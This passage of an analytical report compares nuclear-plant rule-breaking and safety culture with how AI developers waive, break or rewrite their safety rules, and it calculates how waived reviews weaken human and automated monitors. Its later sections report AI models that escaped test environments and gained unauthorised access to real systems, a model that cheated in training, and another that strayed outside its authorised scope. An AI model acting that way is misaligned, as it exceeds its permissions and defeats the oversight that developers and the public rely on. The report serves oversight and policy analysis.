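Before: 100 − 30 = 70 unreported departures

After: 80 − 4 = 76 unreported departures

Staff depart from procedure less often, but they also report fewer departures, so the plant has less chance to correct the causes. Managers who judge the policy by the number of reports will think it has almost eliminated the problem. With other figures the policy could do more good than harm, for instance if staff had reported hardly any departures before it.

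The usual reply is a "just culture", an idea that Reason did much to spread. Under it, an organisation encourages people to report what went wrong and does not punish honest errors, but still punishes recklessness and sabotage. Violations are the hard case, because they are deliberate without necessarily being reckless. One common test, called substitution, is whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same in the same situation. If four of the five shifts at Sellafield really were falsifying data, the workers there passed that test. Dismissing five of them would then have removed some of the people who copied spreadsheets without removing the reasons for copying them. A weakness of the test is that the more widespread a dangerous habit is, the more easily each person passes.

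A licensee can reduce the conflict between deterrence and reporting by treating a departure from procedure separately from its concealment. An operator who waited and reported the delay would get help with the false alarms, while one who falsified the log would face discipline. This does not entirely protect the person who reports, because under 10 CFR 50.5 an employee who admits to knowingly breaking a procedure has supplied the evidence of intent that the NRC would otherwise have to find.

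The case for punishment is stronger for managers who break rules to save money. They have more time to weigh the consequences than an operator on a night shift, and their decisions tend to leave written records, so detection is more likely. However, managers often decide whom to discipline. In 2001 a member of Parliament asked how many workers, managers and directors BNFL had dismissed or disciplined over the false data. The minister replied that the details were a matter for the company (Hansard, 2001).

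## Safety culture as an answer to rule-breaking

Managers and inspectors can punish only the departures from procedure that they detect. Safety culture is the set of shared attitudes and practices that determine how much priority safety gets in an organisation. Its advocates want people to follow the procedure even on a night shift when nobody is checking and compliance will spoil a tank of product.

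### From Chernobyl to a definition

INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl, arguing that plants needed such a culture as well as properly approved procedures. The idea was partly a response to the operators' supposed violations, but INSAG later withdrew several of those allegations.

A later INSAG report, *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991), defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes safety issues at a nuclear plant an overriding priority, so that they receive "the attention warranted by their significance". Siegl, Clarke and colleagues quote this definition in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*. The definition allows for proportion, since a worn label on the reserve valve deserves immediate attention but one on a store cupboard can wait. ONR's *Nuclear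 Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* likewise warns that a misaligned culture can contribute to excessive caution and delay.

INSAG-4 asks policy makers to set out a safety policy, make clear who is responsible and provide enough resources. It asks managers to define good practice, train people in it, reward it and check that it happens. It asks individuals to question what they are doing, work carefully and tell others what they find. At the invented plant, the board would accept in writing that the plant will sometimes lose a tank of product to a false alarm. The shift manager would make sure that nobody got into trouble for such a loss, and the operator would go to the valve at once and report the false alarm afterwards.

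INSAG-7, the IAEA's 1992 report, extended the criticism from the Chernobyl control room to the whole Soviet nuclear system, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. Soviet regulations already contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody enforced them, and the regulator could not resist pressure for production. The Soviet commission whose report forms an annex cited psychological studies showing that the Chernobyl staff were a mature and stable group, no better or worse than those at other plants. Unusual personalities therefore did not explain what the staff did.

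### How culture could supply the missing premise

The claim that an operator will fail only 1 time in 1,000 assumes that the operator intends to follow the procedure. Safety culture is a reason to believe this. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) use the theory of planned behaviour, from psychology, to explain how safety culture affects behaviour. A strong safety culture should influence whether people think safe methods matter, whether they think colleagues expect them to use those methods, and whether they feel able to use them despite competing demands.

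The second of these is especially useful when no manager is present. ONR's definition of safety culture includes "behavioural norms that consistently emphasise safety over competing goals", and people enforce such norms on one another. If an operator at the invented plant stays seated after the alarm, a colleague will ask why.

A better safety culture could make failure much less likely. In the earlier example, operators departed from the procedure on 1 alarm in 50, and the total chance of failure was about 0.011. If a better culture reduced departures to 1 alarm in 500 and nothing else changed, the total chance of failure would fall to about 0.002.

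Colleagues can enforce a bad norm as effectively as a good one. If everyone on the shift waits for the alarm to clear, a new operator who runs to the valve and spoils the tank over a false alarm will soon learn to wait too. Attitudes may also change without much effect on behaviour. The offshore workers whom Hudson and colleagues studied did not want to break rules, but expected to have to. If a culture programme leaves the false alarms in place, operators may come to sincerely value safety and still wait for alarms to clear.

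### How licensees and regulators assess it

The IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016) requires everyone in an organisation, from senior managers downwards, to foster a strong safety culture. Senior managers must regularly commission assessments of the culture and of leadership for safety, covering every level and function. Some of these must be independent. Managers must share the results with staff and act on them.

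ONR expects licensees to assess their safety culture, although British law does not prescribe safety culture. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025), sets a minimum of a full self-assessment every five years, a full independent assessment every ten, and a brief check, such as a short survey, every year.

A full assessment usually begins with a survey of the workforce. The assessors then use interviews, group discussions, documents and observation to explain the results. If the night shift at the invented plant gave its managers low marks, for example, an interviewer might learn that a manager had reprimanded an operator over a spoiled tank. ONR considers a survey alone inadequate in most cases. It suggests that an experienced assessor may need about 16 interviews or eight group discussions, and should not rely on volunteers, because people who do not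 volunteer often have valuable views. Independent assessors should come from outside the organisation's culture, since insiders may not notice assumptions they share.

ONR recommends the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI), a survey that Siegl and colleagues at the University of Manchester developed for ONR. The full version has 60 questions on senior leadership, line management, accountability, challenge, reporting, and how valued and engaged people feel. According to ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026), more than half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites adopted the survey in its first year.

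Inspectors also look for signs of a site's culture during ordinary visits. ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors* lists nine warning flags, including overconfidence, decisions that put production before safety, and non-compliance that people tolerate until it becomes normal. A single observation means little, so inspectors collect observations and look for patterns. *Using Cultural "Warning Flags" within the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (Sugden, 2024) describes a pilot in which about 20 inspectors and assessors working at two licensed sites recorded around 30 observations a month, both good and bad.

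Regulators have cultures too. *An Independent Culture Assessment of the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (ONR, 2023) found that the regulator's culture supported its mission but also posed "challenges and threats".

### The survey of American plants

The best evidence that culture scores are related to plant performance comes from Morrow and colleagues. Two worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that owns the survey data. Between June and August 2010, the survey's administrators invited 6,333 randomly selected people at American nuclear plants to take part. The researchers used 2,876 responses from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. Staff rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7, and the average score was 5.61.

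The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 performance measures for 2010 and again for 2011. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 means there is a perfect inverse one. Negative correlations here mean that sites with higher scores tended to have fewer problems.

| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
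| Allegations made to the NRC by people at the site | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level, so it is unlikely to explain 13. But the relationships are modest. The correlation with shutdowns in 2010 was −0.37, which means that differences in culture scores accounted for about 14 per cent of the variance in shutdowns that year.

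The correlations do not show that culture caused the better performance. An emergency shutdown may make staff think less of their managers, and the 2010 figures covered the whole year, including the months before the survey. A well-funded plant may also have both better equipment and happier staff. The 2011 results came after the survey, but a plant with problems in one year is likely to have them in the next, and these correlations do not adjust for that. Morrow and colleagues make no causal claim and call their findings exploratory.

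None of the 11 measures counts deliberate departures from procedure. The closest is probably events caused by human error, which may result from not following procedures, but its correlation with safety culture was no longer significant in 2011. Staff at good and bad plants alike said that raising safety concerns was their responsibility. Their answers to the questions on personal responsibility averaged 6.54 out of 7 and were unrelated to most of the performance measures.

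Research in other industries gives some support to the proposed mechanism. Morrow and colleagues summarise a five-year study by Neal and Griffin (2006). In that study, a group's view of how much safety mattered predicted its members' motivation, which influenced how safely they behaved. Safe behaviour predicted accident rates in the following year, but the group's view of safety did not.

### Newer British results

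Siegl and colleagues tested the NISCI on 952 people at eight of Britain's 17 nuclear licensees, then on 3,480 people at 15 of them. In the second survey, the six dimensions of culture accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in how staff rated their organisation's safety performance, and 17 per cent in how they rated their own. "Informed compliance" was one of the four strongest predictors of the organisational ratings.

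These figures are larger than most of the American ones, but the same people rated both the culture and the performance. Someone who is fed up with the company may mark it down on both. The researchers did not use accident or incident data, because such events are rare and the licensees had no common way of measuring them. A site that encourages reporting could also look worse in incident data than one where people keep quiet.

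ONR said in *New safety culture measurement tool developed for Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) that the tool "can predict safety performance" when used alongside other data. The 48 per cent figure does not establish this, because staff answered both sets of questions in the same survey. Licensees that repeat the survey could test the claim better by comparing one year's scores with the next year's unplanned shutdowns or overdue maintenance.

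### Objections and replies

Investigators often discover a poor culture only after an accident, as Sugden acknowledges. If the accident is their main evidence that the culture was poor, they cannot use the culture to explain the accident. INSAG came close to this circular reasoning in its account of Chernobyl. It treated the long disconnection of the emergency cooling as a sign of poor culture, although the disconnection did not contribute to the explosion. INSAG also assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants. If they were, culture cannot explain why unit 4 exploded and other Soviet reactors did not.

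As with drift, the best reply is to record the signs beforehand, which ONR's inspectors now do. However, ONR derived its flags largely from accident investigations, and the same faults may be common at sites that never have an accident. Sugden's pilot tested whether the flags were practical and acceptable, but not whether they predicted incidents. ONR could test that by comparing its inspectors' observations with later incidents at every site. The NRC's procedure for assessing culture sensibly warns inspectors that a particular failing "may or may not" result from a weak safety culture.

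Surveys also measure what people say, which may differ from what they do. A Brookhaven National Laboratory paper, *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, reports that, at one plant, a specialised safety culture scale failed to distinguish between groups that the researchers expected to differ. The American survey did better, since its scores were related to records that the respondents did not write. Interviews and observation can add detail, but an operator who hides a habit from an inspector may also hide it from an interviewer.

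Even a good survey will give high scores to some plants that later do badly. If culture scores and shutdowns both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.37 would mean that about 38 per cent of plants with above-average scores had more shutdowns than average. A high score may also reflect the wrong kind of safety. ONR, citing a 2007 report on BP's American refineries, warns that an organisation can be good at preventing everyday injuries without being good at controlling the hazards of its process. For example, staff may always hold the handrail but reach a valve ten minutes late. The American survey results fit this distinction, because scores on a survey about nuclear safety had no significant correlation with injuries. Assessors can reduce the problem by asking specifically about nuclear hazards.

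The most serious worry is that managers will blame culture when the fault lies in a design or a rule. British Rail's shunters had to stand between moving wagons because the shackles were too short, and a campaign about values would not have fixed that. INSAG's first recommendation in 1986 was to design plants to be "as far as possible invulnerable to operator error and to deliberate violation". After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities reportedly introduced an operating limit and a two-key system to stop staff from bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was running.

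Defenders of safety culture can reply that INSAG-7 criticised the designers' culture as well as the operators'. ONR also includes an organisation's structures and management systems in its definition, and in its guide it asks licensees to correct underlying causes rather than symptoms. This reply is fair if the licensee then changes the equipment or the rule. But a broader definition of culture explains less, because if a faulty control rod, a weak regulator and a careless operator all count as poor culture, an investigator still has to say which of them mattered and what to change.

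### What a safety case may claim

A licensee may reasonably use safety culture as supporting evidence that people will follow a procedure, but it should not reduce a human error probability because of a good survey score. None of these studies shows how often people at a site with a given score deliberately depart from procedure. SPAR-H's adjustment for safety culture does not provide that frequency either, because it only scales the error rate. Morrow and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed score above which a culture counts as healthy.

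A culture programme is weaker evidence still, because it shows only what the licensee hopes to achieve. A literature review that PNNL, an American national laboratory, carried out for the NRC called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain a safety culture. The licensee should therefore claim credit for observed behaviour rather than for the programme meant to produce it.

The claim should also concern a particular action. "We have a strong safety culture" tells an inspector little about the reserve valve. A more useful claim is that operators go to the valve at once even when they suspect a false alarm. The licensee could support it with:

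- recorded times between past alarms and the operator's departure for the valve
- interviews in which operators say what they expect to do at the next alarm
- records showing how quickly managers dealt with reports of false alarms
- evidence of how managers treated the last operator who spoiled a tank by following the procedure.

This would help an inspector judge whether compliance "is assured", as ONR's assessment principles require. It should not replace a reasonably practicable engineered safeguard, such as a lock that holds the valve open.

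Bad findings deserve more weight than good ones. If several operators say that everyone waits, the licensee should reconsider the 1 in 1,000 claim, however high the site's survey score is. If they all say they go at once, the analyst still needs the recorded times. ONR treats culture assessments as an important part of the periodic review of a safety case, but how operators respond could change within weeks of a new production bonus. After a change like that, the licensee should repeat the timings and interviews without waiting for the next full assessment.

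## Staff who waive safeguards at AI developers

AI developers also rely on staff to apply safeguards when the rules require them. The large developers set out many of these rules in safety frameworks, which are company policies on the tests and protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

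### Breaking, waiving and rewriting

Suppose a developer requires two people to review every change to the instructions behind its public chatbot. A change could still reach the public without two reviews in four ways:

| What happens | Kind of act | Where an auditor would find it |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer skips the review without permission. | Breaking the rule | Access logs |
| The head of safety, who may grant exceptions, lets one urgent change through. | Waiving the rule | The record of waivers |
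| The board decides that one reviewer is enough. | Rewriting the rule | Earlier versions of the policy |
| A software fault releases the change too early. | Error | Tests of the review system |

Only the engineer has committed a violation, assuming he or she meant no harm. But in all four cases the public gets a chatbot without two people having checked it, so a count of violations would miss three of the cases.

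A developer that finds a rule inconvenient can often choose whether to violate it, waive it, or change it. An engineer doesn't violate the rule if the head of safety has signed a request to waive it, and nobody needs a waiver if the board has changed the rule.

### Unauthorised changes at xAI

The clearest published case of a broken rule comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever users asked. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May (quoted in Gizmodo, *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*). A prompt here means the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each user's message. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) says an employee made the change. xAI already had a review process for such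 changes and admitted that this process "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

Whether this was a violation or sabotage depends on the employee's intent, which is unclear. The account is also xAI's own, and a company may prefer to blame one employee. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Two unauthorised changes in about three months suggest that the review was easy to skip, regardless of who was responsible.

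xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt on their own, and it published its prompts. Publication helps outsiders notice a change, as long as the published prompt is the one in use. In May the replies were so strange that users noticed almost at once. A subtler instruction might have lasted much longer.

### Four departures and what followed them

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found four ways it had fallen short. It lists them on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026).

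| What the policy required | What Anthropic did | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Use certain placeholder tasks to test autonomy | Used tasks it thought were better, without updating the policy | Clarified the policy, which it considered ambiguous |
| Test what a model can do at its best | Left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance | Began tracking such gaps |
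| Design tests with a sixfold margin for larger models | Relied on rough predictions in one domain | Changed the policy to acknowledge this |

Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. It did not say who made each decision or whether they knew they were departing from the policy, so it is hard to tell deliberate violations from errors.

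In three of the four cases Anthropic changed or clarified the rule. JCO also revised its manual to match what its staff were doing, but hid the revision from its regulator, whereas Anthropic published both the departures and the new rules. Testing every three months had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, which gave Anthropic a reason to double the interval. A three-day delay does not by itself justify that change.

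*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a later complaint, alleges that the company released a much more capable model without publishing the analysis its policy called for. This is an outsider's reading of the policy, not the finding of an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its rules on when it must publish such analyses.

### A dispute about what the rule meant

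OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. This was the first launch OpenAI had classified this way, and the company said it was activating the associated safeguards.

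The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out some of the required safeguards. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group argues that the model's classification should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which cover cases where the model itself acts deceptively or sabotages work. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it did not think this model could do that.

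OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about whether OpenAI followed its rule. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke the rule, and the explanation in its safety report effectively rewrote it unofficially. The timing counts against OpenAI because it clarified the wording in a report released with the model, and a developer is easier to believe when it settles an ambiguity before it has a product waiting.

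The dispute matters legally because of a 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project has only made an accusation, and a court would have to decide what the framework meant before ruling on it.

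SB 53 treats rewriting a framework much more lightly than breaking it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have a legal reason to write vague rules, and to rewrite a rule before breaking it. Holding them to whatever they first wrote would also have drawbacks, since some early rules were poor.

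A similar argument began in July 2026 over "Critical", the level above High, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that one of these models appeared to meet the Critical criteria (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). If it did, the framework required OpenAI to have certain safeguards before continuing development. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, agreed with Calvin, partly because the model had operated independently for so long. Axios reported on 1 September that OpenAI had named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, but that does not settle whether OpenAI should have applied the label in July.

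### Dropping a pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. By May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had some flexibility. If the company could not apply the required safeguards at once, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means in the meantime.

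Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent. It gives its main reason in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations:

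- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

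Both conditions require evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects it will often have too little to tell whether they apply. It has not promised to delay in the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless, but it says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic rewrote the policy through its own approval procedure, so nobody had to break or waive the old pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone writing as a member of the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already asked what a commitment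 means if a company can retreat from it without public scrutiny. Anthropic answered that its board has to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it to account.

Anthropic's argument about careless competitors resembles the best argument for breaking a rule in an emergency, that waiting would be dangerous. At Fukushima, Yoshida could point to a reactor that was losing water. The danger Anthropic cites depends on a forecast of what its rivals would do and how much its own research would help, and the company also earns money by continuing. The argument could still be correct, but someone without a stake in the answer should test it.

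Other rewrites have been smaller. In May 2025, the same month it first deployed models under a stricter safety standard, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. In May 2026 it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's models may well have met the old threshold, since The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's view that they may significantly help people who want to make such weapons but do not meet the new threshold.

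Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and some of the changes made it stricter. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review. Changes like this make it hard to call the whole series a drift towards weaker rules. A reader can judge a particular change by applying the old and new wording to the same model and comparing the results.

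### Safeguards that were off in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had deliberately turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards, which was an authorised exception, because testers cannot measure what a model can do if those safeguards block it. But the models had internet access by mistake, because a test environment run by another organisation had not been closed off.

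Together they left very little protection. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, much as a nuclear licensee should check the remaining channels before bypassing one.

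According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic's error went undetected for about three months after the earliest incident in April. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Another finding comes closer to a human decision to proceed without a safeguard. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks in artificial environments. A faulty environment can reward cheating. Automated monitors flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. The reviewers apparently had the authority to dismiss flags, and Anthropic does not suggest that they knew the flags were right, so the dismissals were errors of judgement. They still resemble the way an operator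 gets used to dismissing alarms after hearing too many false ones.

The largest known gap in safeguards also seems to have been an error. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its own models, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

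Anthropic had published a risk assessment in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and it thinks similar problems may exist elsewhere. Anthropic had also admitted to making errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. It said its standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

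### When developers stopped

Developers have also held back work to their own disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, and fixed those before using them again. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. After the July incidents it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Some of these were still paused at the end of August.

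Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. Reuters reported the same month that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are good evidence that developers do not always put the schedule first. Anthropic's April freeze is especially useful because the company had not yet discovered the incidents it reported in July. Most of the other pauses followed an embarrassing failure, when the pressure to stop was unusually strong. The decisions also provide little evidence of how developers act in ordinary weeks. A company may stop a training run for a month and still let a manager skip a review on a busy Friday, and outsiders will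 hear only about the pause.

### "A reviewer will stop it"

Developers often rely on a reviewer, human or automated, to stop a dangerous action by an AI agent. Suppose reviewers miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions, and managers waive 4 per cent of reviews to save time. Every dangerous action in the waived group goes through, so the share that nobody stops is:

0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.048 + 0.04 = 0.088, or 8.8 per cent

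This is the formula used earlier for violations at the invented plant. Here the manager had authority to waive the review, but that does not change the result.

If staff waive review 4 per cent of the time, no reviewer can bring the total miss rate below 4 per cent. A reviewer who misses only 1 per cent would bring it down to about 5 per cent. Adding a second reviewer does not remove this limit. Two independent reviewers who each miss 5 per cent would together miss 0.25 per cent, but if each waiver removes both of them, the total is about 4.2 per cent, or roughly 17 times as high.

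The calculation also assumes that managers waive reviews at random. They may be more likely to do so for urgent jobs, or for agents with wide access to the company's systems, and those are the jobs in which a bad action could do most harm. If managers waive 12 per cent of the reviews that would have caught something dangerous, the total is:

0.88 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.164, or 16.4 per cent

The company's records could still show an overall waiver rate of 4 per cent.

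Reviewers can also look at a warning and reject it, as they did at Anthropic. If a monitor flags 90 of every 100 faulty environments and people wrongly dismiss one flag in ten, 19 of the 100 remain in use. A heavy workload probably makes this worse. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on every flag.

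A developer can measure some of this by planting harmless test cases that look dangerous. If reviewers catch 59 out of 59, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of such cases. But the test cases need to arrive the way real work does, including on busy days and from senior staff. If the tester ensures that every case is reviewed, the result won't reflect how often staff waive the review.

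### Which nuclear practices transfer

The steps for bypassing a safeguard at a nuclear plant, which include independent approval, a log and a time limit, would suit many waivers at an AI developer. The log should be easy to keep, because software can record every skipped review automatically.

However, the record has to be separate from the safeguard. In the case of the 133 million exchanges, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the staff who might have noticed had no logs to check.

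An expiry date might have exposed that gap much sooner. Suppose the exemption had lapsed every 30 days, and each renewal had given somebody a 1 in 4 chance of noticing that it covered contractors. The chance of discovery would have been 58 per cent after three renewals and 96 per cent after eleven, which is about how many the period would have allowed. Fixed technical limits can also help. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends, which would act as an interlock.

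Reporting is much slower than in the nuclear industry, where an American plant has an hour to report an emergency departure. Anthropic's current policy is to keep to the protections described in its published Risk Reports or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. The reports come out every three to six months and may not cover the last 30 days, so the public might learn of a deviation about seven months after it began. A deviation from an AI policy is seldom as urgent as a nuclear emergency, but seven months is long enough for an exception to become normal practice.

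Other parts of nuclear practice have no good equivalent at AI developers yet. A nuclear engineer can calculate the effect of bypassing a sensor, but AI developers rarely have good enough data on failure rates to do the same for a waiver, so an approver has to rely much more on judgement. Developers have less need for emergency exceptions, because they can usually stop a training run without creating a new danger, whereas a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

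The biggest difference is who controls the rules. A nuclear licensee writes its own safety case but answers to an independent regulator. At most AI developers, the company that wants to release a model also writes the rule, interprets it and can change it. At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, approves models for release and receives reports of non-compliance. The board must approve any change to the policy. The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. An independent approver for waivers would be useful, but could not stop the company from rewriting the rule.

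### Whistleblowers and outside reviewers

Employees are often the only people who know that a colleague has waived a safeguard. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the Act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also protects them if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. An engineer on a product team may fall outside these provisions, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law. Waiving or rewriting a safeguard may not break any law, in which case the employee has to show how dangerous it was.

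AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the first published version of Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches of its policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously, and they can go to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one board member must receive it. An update in early 2026 added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is sensible, because an employee who is unsure what a rule means may not want to accuse anybody.

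Outside reviewers can examine what employees are reluctant to report. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its main procedures. Such a review could reveal a missing approval, but it does not cover whether the decisions were good. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not asked by August 2026.

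METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has shown that an outside reviewer can disagree in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. But unlike ONR, which can refuse a licence, METR had no power to stop anything.

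SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Developers have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but they could describe very little. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A body with that role would need access to the waiver log and earlier versions of the rules, and the authority to refuse rule changes.
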